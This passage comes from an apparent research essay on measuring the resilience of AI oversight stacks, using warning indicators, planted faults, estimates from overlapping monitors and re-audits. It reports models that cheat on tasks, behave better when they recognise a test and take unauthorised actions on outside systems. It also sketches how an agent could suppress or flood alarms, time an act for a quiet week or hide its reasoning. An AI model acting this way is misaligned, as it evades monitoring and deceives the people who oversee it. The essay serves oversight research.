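Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, tested the indicators on daily closing prices of the Dow Jones index. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, AC1 showed a weak trend or none, while variance rose strongly before all four. Fast and slow fluctuations grew similarly, so there was no spectral reddening either. Two other American indices and two European ones gave similar results, though the statistical support was weaker for some crashes.

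The team also searched the whole 115-year record for similar rises, which guards against the prosecutor's fallacy. It found 16, of which it counted nine as warnings and seven as false alarms, with no missed crashes. The count of nine is generous. One of the warnings ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash it was counted as predicting. Another preceded a 1983 crisis in Israel that had no obvious connection to American share prices. A third began in December 1995, so an investor who acted on it would have stayed out of a booming market for over four years before the dot-com crash.

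Guttal and colleagues think the shocks grew stronger while recovery stayed just as fast, which would raise variance but not AC1. They simulated the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*h* + 3*x* − *x*³ with added noise, which has a fold at *h* = 2. When *h* is held at 0, far from the fold, the recovery rate stays at 6. Strengthening the noise still eventually makes the system jump to its other state, after a rise in variance but no trend in AC1.

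Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found much less of a pattern. They measured trends over the last 200 and 500 trading days before four crises, using windows of 100 and 250 days. The table gives Kendall's τ. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rates on bank loans and on US government debt, and the VIX measures how volatile investors expect the S&P 500 to be.

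| Crisis and record | AC1, 100-day window | AC1, 250-day window | Standard deviation, 100-day window | Standard deviation, 250-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | −0.57 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | −0.56 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
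| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 | −0.38 | −0.86 | 0.33 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.74 | −0.39 |

The trend in each indicator changes sign with the window in three of the six rows. The ordinary significance formula makes nearly all the trends look highly significant because it ignores the overlap between windows. To correct for this, Diks and colleagues built 1,000 artificial price records from randomly drawn daily returns and counted how many had a trend at least as high as the real one.

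Diks and colleagues ran 36 such tests, including some on a third indicator that can detect nonlinear dependence. Two were significant at the 5% level, and 1.8 would be expected by chance. One was no longer significant after they corrected for a change in the distribution of the data. The other was the rise in AC1 before Black Monday, which appeared only with the shorter window. They treat it as evidence of slowing, but it could easily be luck.

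Diks and colleagues found no rise in standard deviation that was significant at the 5% level. They do not think this contradicts Guttal and colleagues, who studied different crises and used a 500-day window, which Diks and colleagues had considered unrealistically long. Rising variance is therefore a possible but unestablished warning sign in markets.

Later researchers have tried other signals. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (2019) looks for changes in how information spreads through a network of markets. *Early warning signs of financial market turmoils* (2020) derives three indicators from three models of how traders behave, and only one measures slowing. Choosing an indicator this way requires some idea of how the participants respond to one another.

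### What learning traders explain

Diks and colleagues offer five possible reasons for their weak results, one of which is that markets consist of "atoms that can think". Traders learn, form expectations and may react to the warning itself, so a warning could set off the panic it predicts. Overseers could cause a similar problem if they answered every alarm by sending more cases to a review team that was already overloaded.

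Learning probably explains why the method suits share prices so badly. If prices reliably returned to a resting value after each shock, traders could profit by buying below that value and selling above it, and their trades would remove the pattern. Prices are therefore close to a random walk, in which each day's change is unrelated to the last and nothing pulls the price back. Diks and colleagues list this as another of their five reasons.

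Detrending a pure random walk with the ten-day bandwidth that Diks and colleagues used gives a lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) of about 0.80, similar to the values they measured before Black Monday. The standard formula would turn this into a recovery time of between four and five days, even though a random walk has no equilibrium to recover to. This happens because the smoothed curve follows the price, so the price never strays far from the curve for long. A random walk whose steps gradually got bigger would also produce the rising variance and flat AC1 that Guttal and colleagues found, without any second stable state or threshold.

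There is little reason to think that traders made the indicator fail by adapting to it, since all the crashes in both studies happened before Scheffer and colleagues brought the method to a wide audience in 2009. Crashes can also come without warning when traders don't watch indicators. Guttal and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of a market in which optimists and pessimists convert one another, and found no consistent trend in the indicators before its crashes. Markets show that the indicators can fail in a system whose participants learn, but not what would happen if those participants were trying to keep the indicators from giving a warning.

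### Targets, tainted data and timing

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

People can adapt to an indicator just as AI systems can. Suppose managers reward a review team for keeping the AC1 of its backlog below 0.6. In the backlog model at *p* = 0.48, daily AC1 is 0.84. If the team starts recording the backlog every third day, AC1 drops to 0.58 and the team meets its target, although the backlog is as close to the model's threshold as before.

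Training can have a similar effect on a model without anyone intending it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Measures of alignment have the same weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

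An overseen AI agent can also influence the data behind the indicator, because its actions set off the alarms, fill the review queue and make up the transcripts. If training taught agents to avoid interruptions, fewer cases might reach reviewers, and the shorter queue would reflect the agents' habits rather than the reviewers' spare capacity. This could happen even if no agent knew the indicator existed. An agent that did know might deliberately try to suppress warnings, or to cause repeated false ones, which would teach people to ignore real warnings.

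Finally, a deliberately timed act can, like other sudden shocks, hit an oversight system that is recovering as fast as ever. Unlike with other shocks, an agent, or a person misusing one, chooses the moment. Slower recovery would be a useful warning if they waited until reviewers were overloaded, but if they waited for a week without alarms, quiet weeks would become more dangerous than average.

### Reasons not to give up on the indicator

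A model can't easily learn to influence a statistic that it never sees and that never affects its training. An analyst who calculates AC1 from stored logs and keeps the result out of training therefore creates much less pressure for models to adapt to it than a developer who rewards them for keeping it low. This protection is incomplete, because developers who change their training in response to an alarm are letting the indicator affect it.

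Misbehaviour may also leave traces that later audits can find. In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative AI weakens the signal that developers observe but usually doesn't erase it, although every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same. The model also predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in old models than the original audits did, and EleutherAI found some support for this in Anthropic's published reports.

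*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident from January. That evidence had survived for seven months, but for part of that time a completed search had wrongly suggested that there were only three incidents. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents have generally left plenty of evidence, but argues that developers should still treat such records as untrusted.

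Some signals are largely outside the watched system's influence. An agent can add to the reviewers' workload, but it doesn't decide how many trained reviewers the company employs or how long ago someone last tested the monitors. These signals are less direct than a backlog, and an agent that produces most of the work still affects many other signals, such as overtime. But if the backlog looks stable while the number of reviewers is falling and usage is growing, someone should find out why.

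Many of the ways oversight could weaken, such as understaffing, tired reviewers and endless retries, involve no adversary. In these cases nobody is trying to make the oversight look healthy, so the possibility of a scheming model is not a reason to ignore an overloaded review team.

### Models that recognise a test

The weight these replies deserve depends partly on whether current models behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in November, found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, though the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. His argument is plausible, but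 greater awareness makes a score misleading only if that awareness changes what the model does.

There is some direct evidence that an overseen system can adapt to the indicator. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat. Version 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to version 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

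The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It tested one added line, which peralice picked because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier work, so a typical hint may have a smaller effect. But Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, and then cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark. Someone who tracked only its scores in those environments would have seen misbehaviour nearly disappear.

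Such improvements are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI test of cyber skills. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test, their lower rate is weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

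Developers can't tell whether a model has adapted to the indicator just by counting how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI researchers use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself, and they warn that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. A model that mentions tests less often could therefore be thinking about them less, or it could have stopped writing those thoughts down.

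By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported signs from the institute's own pre-release testing that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The *Loss of Oversight* report had forecast this in May.

These doubts also affect judgements about overall risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. It listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate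 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly lightweight, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. But the reviewers' doubt about the methods would matter even if their best guess was right, because a method that produces a low-risk result whether the risk is low or high gives people no reason to change their estimate of the risk.

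### What an alarm or a quiet week is worth

The same reasoning applies to an early-warning indicator, and the invented example of weekly checks shows by how much. In that example, 2% of weeks end in a serious failure, and the indicator raises an alarm before 80% of the failures and in 20% of the other weeks. Now suppose that recovery slows before only some of the failures. The rest are sudden or deliberate, and happen either at random or only in weeks without an alarm:

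| Failures that follow slowing | Timing of the other failures | Chance of failure after an alarm | Chance of failure in a quiet week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Half | Random | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Half | Only quiet weeks | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| None | Only quiet weeks | 0% | 2.5% |

When half the failures give no warning, an alarm still roughly doubles the estimated risk, from 2% to between 4% and 5%, which justifies at least a look at the review queue. A quiet week is much less reassuring than before, because the risk is now 1.3% or 1.5% instead of 0.5%. In the last row, the indicator is misleading because a quiet week is more dangerous than one with an alarm.

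An overseer won't usually know which row applies. The share of failures that follow slowing has to be estimated from past failures, and an oversight team may have seen few or none. Past failures would also be a poor guide if newer models were better at recognising when people were watching. Taking reassurance from a quiet indicator therefore means assuming something about the model's behaviour, which is what the overseer is trying to check. Taking an alarm seriously requires a weaker assumption, that at least some failures come from overload, neglect or another gradual decline. Investigators would also want to know if an agent had caused the alarm deliberately.

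In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution about its own tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Silence is more informative when there is independent evidence that the search would have found a problem. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search worked, so this silence is more informative than the first. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incident.

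## How could loss of resilience in oversight be measured?

Variance and AC1 are passive statistics that an analyst calculates from records the oversight system already produces. An analyst can instead disturb the system on purpose and time its response. This method was more dependable in Veraart and colleagues' experiment on bacteria, and an oversight team can do something similar with planted tests.

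### Planting a fault

Suppose a company wants to test the oversight of its coding agents. Someone outside the review team writes a transcript in which an agent switches off logging and then copies a file it has no permission to read. They add the transcript to the team's ordinary work, where it should look like any other, and note the time. They keep a private list of planted cases so that nobody retrains a model or shuts down a service because of one.

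The tester then follows the transcript through the stack, recording whether each layer received the fault, whether it flagged it, and how long that took. If the case reaches a human reviewer, the tester also records the decision and how long it took. Testing repair is harder because a fake transcript doesn't break anything that staff would need to fix. The tester has to cause a real but reversible fault. For example, they could disconnect one monitor from a small stream of traffic that a backup monitor also covers, then time how long staff take to notice and reconnect it.

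Catch rates and detection times can change separately, so both are worth recording. According to cybersecurity figures that EleutherAI collected, the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade, while the typical delay before detection has fallen from about 205 days to 11. Changes in attackers' tactics may explain part of the fall.

The tester repeats these measurements at different workloads. For a single reviewer who takes 10 minutes per case, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of 25 minutes at 60% load, 50 minutes at 80% and 200 minutes at 95%. A team could also get these times from ordinary cases, but it needs planted cases to measure the catch rate, because nobody knows how many real faults were missed. If the catch rate falls on busy days, the reviewers are probably keeping up by reading less carefully.

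A few tests are enough to detect a large decline in the catch rate, but detecting a small one takes many. Distinguishing a catch rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 planted faults in each period, by the same statistical standard as before (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection).

Testers can also plant a surge of work instead of a single fault. If they add 20 harmless cases to the queue of each of the two invented review teams, the team that can handle 150 cases a day clears the extra cases in less than half a day, while the team that can handle 102 takes 10 days. Testers can therefore see the difference in spare capacity without waiting for an incident.

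In the backlog model, adding *y*₀ faults at once provides as much information about the recovery rate as watching passively for a time *y*₀²/σ². With σ at 0.1, a surge of 30 faults provides roughly as much as nine days of watching. The formula assumes recovery stays proportional to the disturbance, so it somewhat overstates the benefit, especially for larger surges. Large surges are also dangerous. A surge of 60 faults is harmless at *p* = 0.30, but at *p* = 0.48 it pushes the backlog past the level from which it can recover.

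Even single tests take reviewers' time. If the slower team gets 100 real cases a day and testers add three more, it falls behind permanently.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airport security has used planted tests for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays a message saying the threat was fake if the screener flagged the bag, or reporting a miss if the screener cleared it.

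The fakes also give screeners practice on threats they would otherwise almost never see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Human reviewers of AI transcripts also look for rare faults, so planted faults might keep them alert. But the catch rate could then be higher in a week with many tests than in an ordinary week.

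In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed projection data from a working airport and found that screeners became less accurate over a shift when bags arrived quickly.

The main weakness of testing with fakes is that they can be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of the fake images. They saw visual artefacts in 24% of them and implausible scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one of the two problems. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts can get a good score without getting better at recognising bombs. AI monitors could do the same with artificial transcripts, especially since some models already recognise tests.

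The US General Accounting Office reported in *Aviation Security* (2000) that screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that government agents carried through checkpoints in 1978 tests, and 20% in 1987. It added that screeners did worse still in later tests that more closely resembled what a terrorist might do. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, whereas projected images test only the person at the X-ray screen. An oversight team likewise needs some tests that start with an agent taking an action, because a transcript inserted at the first monitor can't reveal that some agents aren't monitored at all.

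### Estimating what everybody missed

Real faults make a more realistic test than planted ones, but nobody knows how many there were. Two monitors that check the same work can provide an estimate, based on how many faults they both find. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose monitor A finds 60 faults, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found 30 of A's 60 faults, or half. If B finds half of all faults, its 50 imply a total of 100:

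total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults out of an estimated 100, so they missed about 20. The standard error of the estimated total is about 8, so the number missed could plausibly be from 4 to 36.

This works only if B is no more likely to catch a fault that A caught than one that A missed. Suppose there are 200 faults, and each monitor catches 90% of the easy half but only 10% of the hard half. Each monitor then finds about 100 faults, and 82 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 122 faults. Together the monitors have found 118, so they seem to have missed only four, when they have actually missed 82.

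Current monitors tend to share errors, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum, although it can be too high if the monitors specialise in different faults or if false alarms are counted as faults. A third monitor would help detect some kinds of dependence, but adding more monitors can't reveal a type of fault that they all miss.

Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap. *All Monitoring Papers*, by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends combining Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for the best coverage across model families, at $0.89 per grade. A cheap pair of models costs $0.044 per grade. But the correct answers in the paper's tests came from a review process that also used several models, so the results may provide little evidence about faults that all models overlook.

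Testers can plant faults to check how far to trust the estimate. If they plant 100 faults of a given type and the overlap formula gives a total of 65, the monitors share blind spots for that type.

### Auditing old models again

Overlap estimates depend on the monitors available today. Auditors can partly make up for this by retesting an old model with newer methods. If each new method finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits probably missed some.

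EleutherAI proposes collecting these results in a grid, with each model tested by audits of different ages. In its model, an audit with monitoring ability *m* finds a share *m*/(*m* + *e*) of the misbehaviour of a model with evasive ability *e*. The table applies this formula to invented numbers. All three AI models misbehave in 5% of tasks, and both *m* and *e* triple with each generation:

| | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
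|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Second model | 1.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Third model | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

A developer that tests each new model only with the latest audit measures a steady misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. If it always uses the first audit instead, the measured rate falls by four fifths, although the models have only become better at avoiding detection. The problem shows up only when the developer retests the same model with each new audit, because the first model's results then climb towards the true rate of 5%. Once they level off, auditors can work out that the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour.

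EleutherAI found the predicted rise in Anthropic's model cards, the reports published with new models. These cards give scores from 1 to 10 for misaligned behaviour in audits that use a toolkit called Petri. The same model's score tended to rise from one card to the next as Petri moved from version 2.0 to 3.0.

This is fairly weak evidence that the older audits missed misbehaviour. The AI model that judges the transcripts changed with every card, so a stricter judge could also explain the rise. The scores measure how severe the misbehaviour is instead of how often it happens, and EleutherAI read them off bar charts with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Newer versions of the toolkit may also contain situations that the older models never encountered in actual use, so EleutherAI expects the scores to level off only when auditors use situations typical of the older model's time.

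Levelling off would also be inconclusive, since it could mean that progress in auditing had stalled. The results also arrive late. EleutherAI suggests dealing with the delay by using older, better-tested models to build new AI.

Re-auditing is possible only if developers keep the old models, the audits and a representative sample of the work the models did. Some of this is hard to preserve. For example, an agent that searched the web last year would get different results today. Taylor lists logging and reproducibility as neglected areas of oversight research, and the UK AISI report recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour.

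### Simpler rivals

An early-warning indicator is useful only if it adds information to the figures an oversight team would watch anyway. The most obvious of these is the size of the backlog. In the backlog model, detecting the change from *p* = 0.30 to *p* = 0.40 through AC1 or variance took two windows of about 330 days, even with continuous measurement. But the same change also raises the average backlog from 33 faults to 50. With σ at 0.1, an analyst could detect that rise by comparing two windows of 18 days.

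The advantage depends on how strong the noise is. If the shocks were a little over four times as strong, the two methods would need equally long records. AC1 could also do better where something holds the backlog steady, as the controller held the pole's angle steady in the drone researchers' simulations. But a team that has a queue should check its length before calculating anything more complicated.

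The simplest way to track the catch rate is a monthly average, but it is slow to reveal a decline because the good weeks before the change dilute the bad ones after. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a factory quality control method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score that rises with bad results and falls with good ones. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of earlier good results can't offset a recent decline.

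For example, an analyst could add 4 points whenever a layer misses a planted fault, subtract 1 whenever it catches one, and raise the alarm at 12 points. Three misses in a row would be enough. The table gives the average number of tests before an alarm, starting from zero:

| Share of planted faults missed | Tests before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% (healthy) | 348 |
| 30% | 19 |
| 50% | 8 |

If one fault is planted each day, a healthy layer would trigger a false alarm about once a year, and a layer that had begun to miss 30% of the planted faults would usually trigger a correct alarm within three weeks.

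These figures assume that each result is independent of the last. Each backlog reading depends on the one before it, so applying CUSUM to the readings without an adjustment would produce many more false alarms.

How quickly a loop recovers largely determines which measurements suit it:

| Measurement | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and AC1 | Loops that recover in minutes or hours | Software updates interrupt the record |
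| Backlog and load | Any layer with a queue | Careless reviews can keep the queue short |
| CUSUM on planted tests | Single layers that handle many cases | Planted faults may be unrealistic |
| Overlap between monitors | Monthly estimates of missed faults | Shared blind spots |
| Re-auditing old models | The slow loop of finding and training out misbehaviour | Results come late |

Variance and AC1 aren't practical measures for the slow loop, because they would require decades of data. Developers can instead track how long each known kind of misbehaviour takes to disappear, and re-audit old models to check whether it was removed or just became harder to detect.

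### What developers measure now

In October 2026, OpenAI gave one of the fullest public accounts of internal monitoring, covering what its monitors had found in internal traffic and how the company tests them. In December, it described its alignment measurements more broadly, which also include simulated deployments, and discussed the limitations of each approach.

OpenAI's simulated attacks on its monitors are planted tests, so the industry already has much of what it needs to measure resilience. However, outsiders can learn only a limited amount from the published results. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published by early 2026. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reached a human. OpenAI reported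 that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, but this is not very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Later stages can greatly reduce the share of attacks that lead to action. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a second filter passes on 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. Then only about half of the attacks lead to any action. GovAI recommends that companies report the result at each stage, along with the share of activity they monitor and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also says the artificial attacks should resemble real ones, since otherwise the figures mean little.

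Outside evaluators could check some of this. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of AI, that they would detect an AI operating inside the company without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

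Most of these measurements describe how well oversight performs on the day of the test. To measure resilience, developers would have to repeat the tests under heavier load or with a layer missing, and publish how the catch rates and delays changed. The delay that GovAI asks for is the closest to a measure of resilience. No developer seems to publish the recovery time, variance or AC1 of its oversight.

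### A decisive trial

Researchers could test whether the early-warning indicators work on oversight, without waiting for a real failure, by building an oversight stack in a sandbox. It would have AI agents doing routine tasks, several monitors, and a review queue handled by another model. The researchers would then weaken the stack in known steps until it failed, much as van Beers and colleagues did with their simulated cart and pole. Because the stack is software, they could run hundreds of copies at once, and its fast layers would keep each run short.

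The comparison matters as much as the degradation. The trial would need at least these groups, with copies assigned to them at random:

| Group | What the researchers change | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | How often each indicator raises a false alarm |
| Harmless update | They swap in a different monitor of equal quality | Whether maintenance sets off alarms |
| Overload with retries | Review capacity falls in steps, and blocked agents try again | Whether the indicators warn of a tipping point |
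| Overload without retries | Review capacity falls in the same steps | Whether they respond differently when the feedback is missing |
| Failing monitor | One monitor misses more faults at each step | Whether they notice a loss that creates no backlog |
| Sudden fault | All monitors stop at once | How the indicators behave when no warning is possible |

Before starting, the researchers would write down what counts as failure, for example a backlog of more than 1,000 cases or a stack that misses half of the planted faults. They would also use a separate batch of healthy copies to set the indicators, windows and alarm thresholds. Detrending needs care because an oversight stack has no motor with a known speed. As a fallback for such cases, van Beers and colleagues suggest choosing the amount of smoothing so that each remaining value depends only on the previous one plus a random shock.

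Every method should get the same allowance for false alarms. The researchers could set each threshold so that 5% of the healthy copies raise an alarm at some point during a full run. They would then calculate variance and AC1 on the same copies as the backlog, the load, the average catch rate and CUSUM, and compare three results:

- AUC at each step, comparing copies that go on to fail with those that don't.
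- Lead time, the delay between the alarm and the failure. A warning of one hour is no use if it takes a day to bring in more reviewers.
- False alarms, counted separately for the controls and the harmless updates.

With 100 failing and 100 surviving copies, a worthless indicator's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the ten beehives. An indicator with a true AUC of 0.62 or more could probably be distinguished from a worthless one. Showing that AC1 is a better indicator than the backlog could take more copies, because the difference between two useful indicators may be small.

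The researchers should also say in advance which results would count against the idea. If AC1 gave no earlier warning than queue length in the overload groups, there would be little reason to use it for those failures. If AC1 rose just as much without retries as with them, it would be measuring a loss of capacity rather than an approaching tipping point, although that measurement could still be useful. The most favourable result would be a rise in AC1 at a step where the backlog and catch rate still looked normal.

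In a second round, experimenters could tell the agents about the indicator and reward them for preventing alarms. The slow loop would remain untested, and an indicator that works in a sandbox might not work with human reviewers, who get tired and change jobs. The next step would therefore be to run the indicator on a real stack for some months without acting on it, recording every alarm and failure.

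### What to do when an alarm goes off

An alarm from a passive statistic should usually lead to a direct test. Van Beers and colleagues present their indicators as an addition to existing safety checks, and an oversight team has even more reason to treat them that way because it should expect many false alarms.

Suppose that after an alarm there is a 7.5% chance that one layer has decayed from missing 10% of faults to missing 50%. The team tests that layer on eight transcripts, each containing a planted fault. If it misses three or more, the chance that it has decayed rises to about 65%. If it misses fewer, the chance falls to about 1%. Eight transcripts are therefore enough to give a fairly clear answer, as long as the layer doesn't recognise them as tests.

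Someone should first check whether an update or a burst of related faults explains the alarm. If overload may be the cause, the team should also reduce the flow of new cases, for example by postponing the agents' less urgent tasks, before adding tests. For the review team with room for only two extra cases a day, eight planted cases would take four days of spare capacity.

If the tests confirm a weakness, the team can take away the agents' riskiest permissions until staff have repaired the layer and it has passed a new set of tests. Halting a deployment or a training run is expensive, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a failed test in more than one layer or a real fault that nobody caught. The company should decide in advance who can order a halt and on what evidence, because an alarm is most likely to come when the people responsible are already busy. EleutherAI draws a similar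 lesson from its model, in which bad paths often have some warning signs. It recommends that companies and governments build the capacity to respond quickly and forcefully enough.
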